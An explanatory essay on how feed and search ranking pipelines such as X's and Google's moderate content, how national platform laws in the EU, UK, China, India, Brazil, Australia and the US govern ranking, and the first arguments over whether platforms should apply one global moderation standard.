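# Algorithmic accountability for recommender and search systems across countries: whether platforms should apply one moderation standard globally

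## How feeds and search engines moderate, and what a single global standard would mean

Algorithmic accountability is the duty to explain, justify and correct what automated systems do. In social media and search, this duty covers recommender systems, which select and order items without a query from the user, as in the TikTok or Instagram feed, and search systems, which find and order items in response to a query. The companies that run these systems also moderate items by removing them, lowering their rank, labeling them, or hiding them from users in particular countries.

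The largest services operate almost everywhere. Facebook is available in more than 180 countries, as the political scientist Swati Srivastava notes in a video essay for the Social Science Research Council. Those countries disagree about what people may say, so a company must decide whether a rule applies to all its users (a global rule) or only to users in one country or group of countries (a regional rule). Legislators and judges face the same problem when they decide where a law or an order should apply.

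### One video through a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example because the company has published large parts of the code behind its For You feed since 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a single post through the 2025 release, and an imaginary post can follow the same path. A woman in Lagos films police breaking up a demonstration and posts the clip, and a man in Lisbon who does not follow her opens the app.

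X's servers first gather about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the man follows; models of his interests and past interactions find the rest, her clip among them. Filters then discard duplicates, posts he has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. For each post still in the pool, a ranking model estimates how likely this particular viewer is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, 15 kinds of engagement in all. A weighted sum turns the estimates into one score, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write as

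S = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the viewer takes action k, and wₖ is the weight the company gives that action. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, the reply weight had fallen to 5.0. The table shows how such a cut can affect two clips. The probabilities are invented, the sum has only three terms, and the repost and like weights stay at their 2023 values.

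| Clip | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Football | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.95 |

The demonstration ranks ahead under the old weight and behind under the new one, although no content rule has changed. Reversals this large may be uncommon. When Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking and ran it on posts from the 2024 US election, the 2026 weights barely changed the overall order, with a rank correlation of 0.995.

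The 2025 code then applies further multipliers to the sum. By default, one of them cuts a post's score by a quarter if the viewer does not follow the account, which would lower the Lagos clip from 0.70 to about 0.53. Platforms also score things other than engagement. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical study of algorithmic filtering, distinguishes a core ranking, based on predicted engagement, from a full ranking that adds estimates of whether an item is clickbait, low-quality news or posted by a fake account.

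X applies policy filters after ranking. Four of them in the 2025 code, if X switches them on, drop posts that the company's language model, Grok, has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Grok could plausibly flag footage of a police charge as violence. The remaining posts go into the feed among advertisements and suggested accounts. The 2026 code seems to be stricter about posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. X runs 26 extra checks on them, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the repository with the help of AI, which makes it weaker evidence than the audit. The woman's clip might therefore reach her followers but not the man in Lisbon.

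### One query through a search engine

Google divides search into crawling, indexing and serving. Automated crawlers download pages from the web. Google analyses each page and stores the result in an index. The index covers hundreds of billions of pages, according to Google's *How we keep Search relevant and useful*. When someone enters a query, software finds matching pages and ranks them by how helpful they are likely to be. The searcher's location and device can affect the order. Google's staff do not arrange the results by hand.

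A patient might search Google for a surgeon who was once the subject of a malpractice complaint reported in a newspaper. There are several reasons the patient might not see the story. Google may never have indexed it. Google may have ranked it on the sixth page of results, which few people reach; *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) likens deliberately demoting a page in this way to the hidden penalties that social media users complain of. Or Google may have delisted the story, removing the link from some or all results while the newspaper's page stays online. Google leaves objectionable results in place unless its own policies or the law require otherwise.

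Search gives the user one remedy that a feed lacks. A patient who suspects the story exists can add "malpractice" to the query, which may well bring it up unless Google has delisted the link. The man in Lisbon has no query to refine and no reason to think anything is missing.

### Why a demotion is hard to notice

Moderation can enter at almost every stage of the two pipelines, and the traces it leaves for the author differ a good deal.

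| Action | Where it takes effect | What the author can see |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Before candidate selection or indexing | The item is gone, often with a notice |
| Geoblocking (hiding an item in chosen countries) | When a user in one of those countries would load the item | Nothing unusual, if she lives elsewhere |
| Demotion (lowering an item's rank or barring it from recommendation) | Candidate selection, scoring, or the filters after ranking | The item sits on her profile as before |
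| Delisting | When the search engine serves results | The page itself has not changed |
| Labelling | On display | A label or warning, if she looks at the item |

As Grüning and Katsaros (2026) observe in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, platforms usually demote content without telling its author or viewers. They ran two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. In the stronger trial, a filter cut views of offensive posts by 95% for 50,000 members, compared with another 50,000 who saw everything. The filter had no significant effect on thirteen other measures, including visits, reading and posting. This is consistent with few people noticing the filter, but the trial randomised viewers, so it is weak evidence about how authors respond. Grüning and Katsaros also discuss an earlier quasi-experiment on Facebook that bears more directly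 on authors. People whose comments were removed with a notice became less likely to post similar ones, while silent filtering had no significant effect.

Creators who suspect a hidden demotion, or "shadow ban", often look for a drop in engagement, the most common method of diagnosis (44%) in a US survey cited in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026). The paper's own data show why this is a poor test. Ibrahim and Girmay recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts. When they pooled all 556,946 readings, one side of a dispute appeared to be massively suppressed (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰), but the gap disappeared when they counted each account once. The pooled result was misleading because repeated readings of one video are not independent evidence, and because the side that looked suppressed had larger accounts, which lowers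 views per follower. Their design could not rule out the demotion of individual posts. But a creator looking at last week's views has far less data than they did, and so has little hope of telling a demotion from a dull video.

X has begun to disclose some of its moderation. In August 2026 it announced a tool that shows people labels that might limit the visibility of their posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). The tool provides aggregate figures for the past month, and only to people who have posted at least ten times in that period, according to TechCrunch, as excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A month later X began telling users when local law had reduced a post's reach (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

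### Who can demand an answer

For the woman in Lagos, an explanation would identify the step that held her clip back. A justification would give the reason for the rule and show that it applies to footage of a police charge. Correction would mean restoring the clip's reach and, if the classifier repeatedly labels news as violence, fixing it.

The company owes this duty to her, to the man whose feed it assembled without her clip, and to people, such as the surgeon, who are the subject of content they neither posted nor looked for. Regulators and courts can demand an account on behalf of the public, and researchers and journalists need enough access to check it. In this example the author, the viewer and the company may well answer to three different governments, which raises the question of whose rules apply.

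Publishing code meets only part of the duty. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which running code depended on something X had left out of the 2025 release. For instance, outsiders could see that a "spam" label from Grok would remove a post, but not how posts get that label. They also cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use. Companies have a reason to withhold some details, since people who want to evade a filter also read disclosures. Several people interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) attributed this worry to platforms, while broadly agreeing that secrecy erodes users' trust.

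### Company rules and law

A platform may restrict content because its own rules or a law forbids it, and the two kinds of restriction often cover different territories. Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies* describe a demand from Vietnam concerning 100 pages and profiles linked to overseas political organisations and activists critical of the government. Meta found that the content did not break its Community Standards, which apply to all users, but it temporarily restricted 23 of the pages and profiles, only in Vietnam, and took no action on the other 77. X's *About country withheld content* describes a similar practice of withholding a post only in the jurisdiction whose law requires it.

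So platforms tend to remove a post worldwide if it breaks company rules, but only locally if it breaks local law. However, an official can report a post as a breach of the platform's own terms, and if the company agrees, it removes the post everywhere without anyone invoking a law. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that Meta tell users whether a removal followed from a government request, a breach of the Community Standards or a government's claim that the content broke national law. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* traces that recommendation to a 2021 case in which the company had wrongly removed a post about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party.

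### What "one standard" can mean

People who call for one global standard may mean different things. Some may want the same written rules in every country. Others may want the same enforcement effort, with comparable numbers of reviewers and equally good classifiers for each language. Others want the same results, meaning equal error rates, both for violations missed and for harmless posts wrongly removed. A standard can also cover the ranking objective, meaning the weights and demotions that order the feed, or give users the same appeal rights, including notice, a chance to state their case, and a reviewer who reads their language.

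A platform can have the same written rules in every country without the same detection, ranking or appeals. For example, it might ban threats of violence in identical words in countries A and B, each with 100,000 posts a day, of which 1,000 are threats. In A, it has a large team and a well-trained classifier for the local language, and it catches 900 threats and wrongly removes 500 harmless posts. In B, it depends on user reports and machine translation, and it catches 300 threats and wrongly removes 2,000 harmless posts. A threat in B is therefore seven times as likely to stay up. The feed in A also demotes suspected threats before anyone reviews them, but the feed in B can't because it has no classifier to detect them. Appeals from B go to reviewers who cannot read the posts.

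The details are made up, but Srivastava reports that countries in the Global South have long objected that platforms lack classifiers for their languages and miss the local context of speech. She considers the split between rich markets new. In 2025 Meta announced the end of third-party fact-checking in the United States while it was producing more documentation of its risks for the European Union.

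Treating countries equally in one respect can also produce inequality in another. If the classifier is as accurate in B as in A, but only 100 of B's 100,000 posts are threats, the platform removes 90 threats and about 500 harmless posts there. Roughly 85% of its removals in B are then mistakes, against 36% in A. The same applies to ranking. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes research which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. If so, identical ranking weights would probably put more anger into feeds in a country holding a bitter election than in a calmer neighbour.

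### Three options

Platforms can combine global and regional rules in three ways, and the Vietnamese pages show how they differ. Under a single global rule, Meta would either leave all 100 pages visible in Vietnam, risking the penalties and service restrictions it cites as possible consequences, or hide them from everyone, including Vietnamese people abroad. Under separate regional rules, it would write a rulebook for Vietnam that might be stricter than the rest of the world's on criticism of the state and looser on something else. Under a global minimum with regional additions, the Community Standards would apply everywhere, and a further restriction would apply only in Vietnam. Meta did something close to this with the 23 pages.

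A platform can add rules for one country without blocking content there. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a filter in X's code, written for Brazil's 2026 elections, that removes certain posts from recommendations and treats posts from accounts the viewer follows differently. All country-specific rules depend on the platform knowing, at least roughly, where a user is.

National laws fit a global minimum standard only as long as they add restrictions. Many laws impose a must-remove duty, which requires a platform to take down or hide a kind of content, and a platform can add that to its own rules. A must-keep duty instead forbids a platform to remove or suppress a kind of content or speaker. If one country protects a post that Meta's Community Standards ban, Meta has to make an exception there, and the minimum is no longer global.

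## Finding out which countries' laws apply and what they demand

A company cannot plan its exceptions until it knows which countries' laws bind it. A country's platform laws usually apply if enough people there use the service or if the company targets users there, even if it has no office in the country.

### Users, targeting and size

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the provider has its headquarters. The final text, published by the Council of the EU, requires a "substantial connection to the Union". A provider has one if it has an establishment in the EU, has a large number of users in at least one member state relative to the population, or targets a member state. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough. Prighter's *Recital 8*, a copy of one of the law's explanatory paragraphs,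 lists signs of targeting, such as using a language or currency common in that country, taking orders from people there, or using a national domain.

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* has similar tests of user numbers and targeting. A service also has "links with the United Kingdom" if people there can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. A small suicide forum that has few British members and makes no effort to attract them could therefore come under the Act. Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* goes further and covers any social media service with material that users in Australia can access, unless the government has exempted it.

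Suppose a company runs a video app from Toronto and has no staff abroad. The app has 900,000 monthly users in Portugal, 40,000 in Britain, 300 in Australia and 6 million registered users in India. The Portuguese users are about 8% of the population, which probably counts as significant, so the DSA applies. It is harder to say whether 40,000 is a "significant number" in a country of nearly 70 million, because the section of the UK Act that sets the test gives no figure. A cautious lawyer would also check the harm test. The 300 Australian users are enough for Australia's rules to apply. India's rules apply to intermediaries of any size, but having more than 5 million registered users makes the app a "significant social media intermediary", so the company has to hire a compliance officer who lives in India.

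Size matters most in the EU, where the DSA has two tiers. General rules govern online platforms of all sizes, and a special regime governs services that at least 10% of the EU's population, currently 45 million people, visit each month (Peers, 2026). Companies count their own users. Roblox, a gaming platform, declared 46.6 million, which is 1.6 million above the threshold, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). One feature can be enough to bring a service under the special regime, as when the European Commission designated WhatsApp because of its Channels feature. A service can also leave the regime, as the adult site Stripchat did in 2025.

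A law may apply to a company that has no assets in the country for a court to seize. Governments deal with this by demanding a local presence. The DSA requires a provider with no establishment in the EU to appoint a legal representative there, who can be liable for the provider's breaches. India requires a resident compliance officer for the same purpose. Governments can also press such companies to comply by threatening to block their services outright.

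A law can also apply to a foreign company without regulating what it does everywhere. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, states in *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) that a service with UK links has duties "to protect people in the UK", wherever it is based. The Toronto company could meet those duties with a regional rule for British users and leave the Portuguese feed unchanged.

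### What the world's laws asked for in 2022

The widest survey of these laws is *Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation* (Afina, Buchser and colleagues, 2024), from the think tank Chatham House, which coded 55 laws and proposals on content moderation as they stood in October 2022. Of these, 76% required platforms to remove prohibited content after notification, 46% set a deadline, and 51% covered content that was harmful but legal. Far fewer addressed the systems that spread content, with 20% requiring human rights risk assessments and 16% requiring independent audits. Half provided for restricting or blocking platforms that did not comply.

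The researchers then sorted the laws into five approaches. "Strict custody" laws threaten platform staff with prison. "Independent regulation" relies on an independent overseer and gives more weight to free expression. Laws based on "user rights and capacities" require transparency, complaints and appeals. Under "extensive platform monitoring", companies must search for prohibited content before anyone reports it. Laws in the last group require platforms to moderate content and store data locally, and usually include blocking powers but no independent oversight.

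Neither geography nor type of government predicts very well which group a regime falls into. The ten strict custody regimes include Syria's, Mali's and Tanzania's, but also New Zealand's and South Korea's. Nigeria's 2019 falsehoods bill and its 2022 draft code for internet intermediaries are also in this group, which would matter to X if it had to decide how to handle the Lagos clip. The DSA and the UK's Act each fall into two groups.

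The survey gives a bill that never passed the same weight as a law in force, and Mali the same weight as the EU, so its percentages reflect what legislators were writing more than the laws most users live under. It is also four years old, and much of the important law made since then concerns the design of feeds, chiefly for children.

### The European Union

The DSA defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, provided the national law complies with EU law. It has no list of forbidden speech of its own, so a post can be illegal in Germany and lawful in Portugal. A company that treats the EU as one region therefore still needs some national rules.

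The law expressly defines moderation to include demotion, so a company cannot avoid the rules by ranking a post lower instead of removing it. Its definition of a "recommender system" includes software that orders the results when someone searches within a platform, so it covers TikTok's search box as well as its feed. All platforms except small firms must publish the main parameters of their recommender systems. Designated services must also assess systemic risks, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, pay for audits and give vetted researchers data.

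By August 2026 the European Commission had designated 28 services under the Digital Services Act. Three are search engines: Google Search, with 364 million monthly users in the EU, ChatGPT, with 159 million, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, by the companies' own figures. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT's designation on 31 August was the first for an AI chatbot. The Commission's brief explanation in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) is that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The announcement leaves open how much of a chatbot's ordinary conversation counts as search, although the Commission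 can investigate "any related system".

Fines can reach 6% of annual global turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. The largest fine that PPC Land lists is €550 million, against the shopping site AliExpress in July 2026. X's fine was smaller, at €120 million, for failings that included its advertising archive. Cases about ranking have moved more slowly. The Commission opened an investigation into X's recommender systems in January 2026, and in July it issued preliminary findings on addictive design in Instagram and Facebook, which Meta can contest.

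### The United Kingdom

The UK's rules for children are more specific about what a feed must do. Ofcom's children's codes, in force since July 2025, require providers whose recommender systems pose a medium or high risk to filter harmful content out of children's feeds, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on protecting children under Online Safety Act 2023*. The worst category includes pornography and content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The platform in the ranking example therefore cannot put such a video in a child's feed, however high its predicted probability of engagement.

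The codes are technically optional. RPC's *Ofcom publishes children's online safety codes and risk assessment guidance* notes that a provider may take other measures if they fulfil the legal duty and the provider records why. This gives a global company some room to use a method it already has, but it must justify that choice. The Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

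In its *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026), Ofcom announced legally binding information requests to large platforms about their recommender systems. Two months later, Ofcom (2026) reported that TikTok and YouTube had failed to set out how they would make their feeds safe for children, and said it would step up scrutiny of both.

In June 2026 the British government announced another change to the law, a ban on social media for under-16s, with some new measures due from spring 2027. The existing duties still apply, and Griffiths (2026), in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, reminded companies that Ofcom would enforce them in the meantime. A company that rebuilds its British feed now may have to do so again within a year.

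### China

China was early to regulate ranking itself. Four agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions apply to anyone who uses recommendation algorithms to provide online information services in mainland China. The definition covers personalised feeds, ranked lists, search filtering, content generation and the software that dispatches delivery riders.

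Some of the provisions resemble EU rules. Companies must tell users that they use recommendation algorithms and explain the basic principles. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe their interests. Companies may not design algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending. Other provisions make ranking an instrument of state policy by imposing a duty to amplify, which goes beyond must-remove and must-keep duties. Platforms must promote "mainstream values" and have staff intervene in prominent places such as home pages, trending lists and pop-ups so that the content there conforms to those values.

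The filing registry applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must submit the algorithm's name, type and field of use, and a self-assessment report. The regulator publishes a short description of each algorithm and assigns it a number, which the company must display. The first public list, in August 2022, had 30 entries, including algorithms from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The public descriptions are general and reveal no weights, so an outsider learns much less from them than from X's code. The state can learn a good deal more from the self-assessments.

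The provisions cap fines at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large platform, but other statutes allow far heavier ones. The personal information law sets a maximum of 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. The authorities can also suspend a service. ByteDance avoids much of the conflict with other countries' rules by running separate products, Douyin in mainland China and TikTok elsewhere. Facebook, X and Google Search have no mainland version because China blocks them.

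### India, Brazil and Australia

India's rules emphasize fast removal. Section 79 of its Information Technology Act 2000 shields a platform from liability for users' posts if it follows the government's rules. Since February 2026, these have given platforms three hours, down from 36, to take down unlawful content after a court order or an official notice. Section 69A separately lets the government order content blocked on grounds such as national security and public order, with up to seven years in prison for failing to comply. In September 2025, the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, the portal through which officials send takedown notices.

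None of this specifies how a platform must rank content, although large platforms must review their automated moderation tools for accuracy and bias. The three-hour deadline probably still affects feeds, because it leaves a company little time to weigh whether an order is lawful, and the easiest response is to hide the post in India and dispute the order later.

In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 of the 2014 Marco Civil, the country's basic internet law, was partly unconstitutional. Under Article 19, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. For most illegal content, a platform now risks liability if it ignores a notice from a private person. For defamation and similar offences against honour, liability still requires a court order. For the gravest content, including attacks on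 democracy, terrorism, incitement to suicide and child sexual abuse material, the platform is liable for a "systemic failure" to prevent or remove it, and one isolated post does not prove such a failure.

The ruling's only provision on distribution is that courts presume a platform is liable for illegal content that appears in paid advertisements or paid boosts, or that bot networks spread. The presumption does not cover ordinary feed recommendations. Brazil's children's law, in force since March 2026, is closer to the UK's codes. It applies to services likely to attract minors, wherever the company is based, and requires tools that let parents turn off personalised recommendations.

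Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order the removal of some kinds of material within 24 hours. Under the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, as amended in 2024, platforms should take reasonable steps to make their recommender systems safe. Falling short of an expectation is not illegal, but the commissioner can compel a company to report on what it has done. An industry code places firmer duties on search engines, which must filter pornography and high-impact violence from the results of signed-in users they judge to be minors.

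Australia's best-known rule restricts accounts rather than ranking. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and the maximum penalty was A$49.5 million when the rule took effect. A 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without an account, but she loses the feed built on her history. A company that wants one worldwide design for teenagers' feeds has to decide what to do in Australia, where most of those teenagers should not have accounts.

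### The United States: ranking as speech

American law restrains governments more than platforms. Few federal laws require platforms to remove content. Since May 2026, one of the newest, the Take It Down Act, has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, within 48 hours of a valid request. No federal law governs how platforms must rank content, and the Constitution limits what the states can impose.

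Texas and Florida tested those limits in 2021 with two must-keep laws. Texas forbade the largest platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida restricted the suppression of political candidates and news organisations. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts without a final ruling on either law. But the majority recognised that companies have a First Amendment right in how they moderate content, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. On this view, a feed that a company curates by its own standards resembles a newspaper's choice of articles, and a state may not rebalance it to suit the state's idea of fairness.

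The majority expressly did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of the company's own. X's pipeline is hard to classify this way because it adds up predicted likes and replies, which looks like a response to behaviour, but also filters out posts flagged as gore, which looks like an editorial standard. Both affect what the man in Lisbon sees, and a court would have to decide whether the feed is one act of expression or two separate things.

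### Who is liable for a recommendation

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protects online services by barring anyone from treating them as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Courts disagree about whether this protection applies when a company recommends that information.

The split began with *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's feed showed her a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, let her mother's claims proceed. Relying on *Moody*, the court reasoned that if a company's ranking is its own expression, then its recommendations are its own speech, and Section 230 protects only information from third parties. Judge Patty Shwartz acknowledged that this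 departed from earlier rulings by her own court and others, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

The argument may be too simple. Newspapers express themselves by selecting other people's articles, and that selection makes them publishers. Section 230 forbids courts to treat a platform as a publisher, so Congress may have meant to protect expressive selection. *Moody* did not settle the matter because the majority never addressed Section 230, as AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* points out. In 2025, the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim over Facebook's recommendations.

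The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and so hears many cases against the big platforms, has also kept the older view. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), two Rohingya women sought at least $150 billion on behalf of a class of victims of the violence in Myanmar. They alleged that Facebook's 2009 algorithm promoted hateful posts because they drew more engagement. The court held that matching users with content is publishing, even when the user never asked for it, and so Section 230 barred the claims. The circuit's precedents bound the three judges, but all of them wrote or joined opinions saying that those precedents read the statute too broadly.

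The plaintiffs also argued that Myanmar's law should govern whether Meta had immunity. In such disputes, California courts ask first whether the two laws differ, then whether each jurisdiction has a real interest in applying its own, and finally, if both do, whose interest would suffer more if its law were not applied. The argument failed at the second step. The plaintiffs' expert had found no case in Myanmar about a social media company, and the two statutes he cited dealt with electronic signatures and with harassment over telecommunications networks. The court accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting its people, but found too little evidence of that interest in its law. One judge, Ryan Nelson, would have held that no foreign rule can displace Section 230 in such a case. People harmed in a country with no platform law are therefore poorly placed to sue an American company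 in the United States, and a better statute might not help them.

The plaintiffs may also have lost a more promising argument. They said Facebook users in Myanmar could post in Burmese but could report posts only in English, and the court held that they had forfeited the point by barely mentioning it on appeal. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), an unpublished Ninth Circuit decision of 3 November, a sex-trafficking victim lost her claim over Instagram's recommendations. Her claim that Meta lacked an adequate reporting tool survived Section 230 because Meta could improve the tool without having to monitor what users post. The trial court must still decide whether California law recognises such a claim.

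Other suits are also getting past the early stage. *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits over child social media* (Mion, 2026) reported in August that more than 3,000 suits over addictive design could go ahead. That month, in *California v. Meta*, a Ninth Circuit panel held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to...*, objects that the ruling will force small services as well as large ones to fight costly lawsuits. Huddleston (2026) similarly worries that, under *Anderson*, a platform might be unable to afford a case it would eventually win on First Amendment grounds. These costs are real, but the objection is as much about procedure as about who should be responsible for a recommendation.

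The same recommendation can currently expose a company to a trial in Philadelphia but not in San Francisco. The Supreme Court could resolve this split. In August, Meta filed a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) in a case from Nevada, asking the Court to rule on the scope of Section 230. But in the Rohingya case, Meta had opposed a rehearing by the full Ninth Circuit (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

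### State laws on feeds for minors

Some US states have regulated feeds directly. California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, forbid platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers most feeds that use data about the user to choose or order posts. A chronological feed of accounts the child follows remains lawful, so the laws restrict how platforms rank posts rather than what the posts contain. This makes them easier to defend under the First Amendment than the Texas and Florida laws.

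In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of California's law in place, partly because whether a personalised feed is the company's own expression depends on how the feed works. *Moody* had left that question open. From January 2027 California's law also applies to any user the platform has not reasonably determined to be an adult, so platforms will have to check ages. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules. She proposed a draft in September 2025.

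### The regimes side by side

The table summarizes triggers and duties, and classifies each duty by whether it concerns content (what may appear), design (how the service works) or disclosure (what the company must reveal).

| Regime | Trigger | Duty on algorithms | Maximum penalty | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: DSA | Establishment, significant user numbers or targeting; extra tier at 45 million monthly users | Publish main ranking parameters; extra tier must assess and reduce risks and offer a feed without profiling | 6% of global turnover | Design and disclosure; content under EU and national law |
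| UK: Online Safety Act | Significant user numbers, targeting, or material risk of significant harm | Filter harmful content from children's feeds, or take equally effective measures | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Content and design |
| China: 2022 provisions | Algorithmic recommendation services in mainland China | Promote "mainstream values"; let users switch off personalisation; file influential algorithms | 100,000 yuan under the provisions; more under other laws | All three |
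| India: IT Act and rules | Intermediaries serving India; extra duties above 5 million registered users | No ranking duty; three-hour takedown; review of automated moderation tools by large platforms | Loss of immunity; seven years in prison for defying a blocking order | Mainly content |
| Brazil: 2025 ruling | Services offered to the Brazilian public | Act on notices; prevent systemic failures; presumed liability for paid boosts and bot networks | Damages, with no fixed cap | Mainly content |
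| Brazil: children's law | Services aimed at minors or likely to attract them | Let parents turn off personalised recommendations | 10% of the group's Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per violation | Mainly design |
| Australia: Online Safety Act | Material accessible in Australia | Keep under-16s from holding accounts; filter minors' search results; report on feed safety when asked | A$49.5 million when the age limit began | All three |
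| US: federal law | Claims in US courts | No general ranking duty; courts split on liability for recommendations | Damages if a claim survives | Mostly limits on regulation |
| US: California and New York feed laws | Minors using covered platforms in the state | No personalised feed without a parent's consent | In New York, $5,000 per violation | Design |

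## The case for one global rule

A company that follows all of these regimes can end up hiding a post in Germany and recommending it in Portugal. Supporters of one global rule give five main reasons for it. Some of these reasons support identical rules everywhere, but others support only a global minimum or identical procedures, such as the same notice and appeal rights.

### Equal treatment

One reason is fairness. A platform should protect people equally well from threats and mistaken removals, wherever they live. *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* (2020), by the legal scholar Barrie Sander, describes an apparent failure to do so. In 2017 YouTube introduced an algorithm to find extremist content and removed hundreds of thousands of channels and videos documenting Syria's civil war, some of them potentially valuable to human rights investigators. The company later restored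 some of the material, but critics complained that groups in Europe and the United States with closer ties to YouTube had more success than others in getting their content back. If so, a Syrian witness without those ties had a worse chance of recovering his videos, even though the same written rules applied to him.

But treating everyone alike can be unfair when their circumstances differ. A slur that is merely rude in one country may precede violence in another. David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, was the best-known advocate of a global standard, yet his *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018) criticised companies for treating all protected characteristics as equally vulnerable to abuse. Defenders of a global standard can reply that they want equal protection, which may require different wording in different places.

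Accepting that reply means giving up identical rules, and it still leaves open how much protection everyone should get. Meta would treat all its users equally if it hid the 100 Vietnamese pages worldwide. Fairness is a good argument for identical procedures, but it supports a global minimum only if there is an independent reason to set the minimum at a particular level.

### A standard most governments have accepted

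Kaye found that reason in international human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a 1966 treaty that 170 states had ratified by the time of his report. Its Article 19 protects people's freedom to look for, receive and share any kind of information or idea, "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction passes these tests:

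- Legality: a public rule must be precise enough for people to predict what it forbids, and must limit officials' discretion. Secret rules fail.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. No other aim counts.
- Necessity: the restriction must actually protect that interest, and no less intrusive measure would do so.
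- Proportionality: the protection gained must justify the loss of expression.

Article 20 also requires governments to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Those prohibitions must pass the same tests.

The treaty binds governments, not companies. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 34*, an official interpretation of Article 19, requires governments to protect people from private acts that impair their freedom of expression, as far as the right can apply between private parties. The main text for companies is the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these non-binding principles, companies should avoid harming human rights, check for such harm and remedy it.

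Kaye proposed that companies write the Article 19 tests into their own terms of service. He thought national laws were an unsuitable basis for rules that serve users in many countries, and that companies' private preferences were too unpredictable. His proposal covered ranking as well as removal. He said companies should assess how changes to their feeds affect human rights, explain how data about users' interactions informs the ranking, and let people opt out of it. He also wanted them to publish a body of decided cases, as courts do.

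Sander worked out how each test might apply to a company. Legality is the easiest to apply, since a platform can translate its rules, keep old versions online and publish worked examples. The list of legitimate aims also causes few problems, because "the rights of others" is broad enough to cover most of what platforms already restrict. Necessity is the hardest, because it depends on the place, the time, the platform's size and purpose, and the other measures available. Sander argues that a dominant, general-purpose platform should remove only narrow categories of content but has much more leeway over what it recommends.

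### One demotion, tested

Suppose X has turned on its violence filter and Grok flags the Lagos clip, so people who do not follow the woman never see it in their feeds.

To satisfy the legality requirement, X would need a public rule that lets a user predict whether it will limit her post. "We may limit violent content" is too vague for her to know whether footage of a police charge counts. A rule that named graphic injury, explained how X treats news footage and gave examples would probably meet the requirement.

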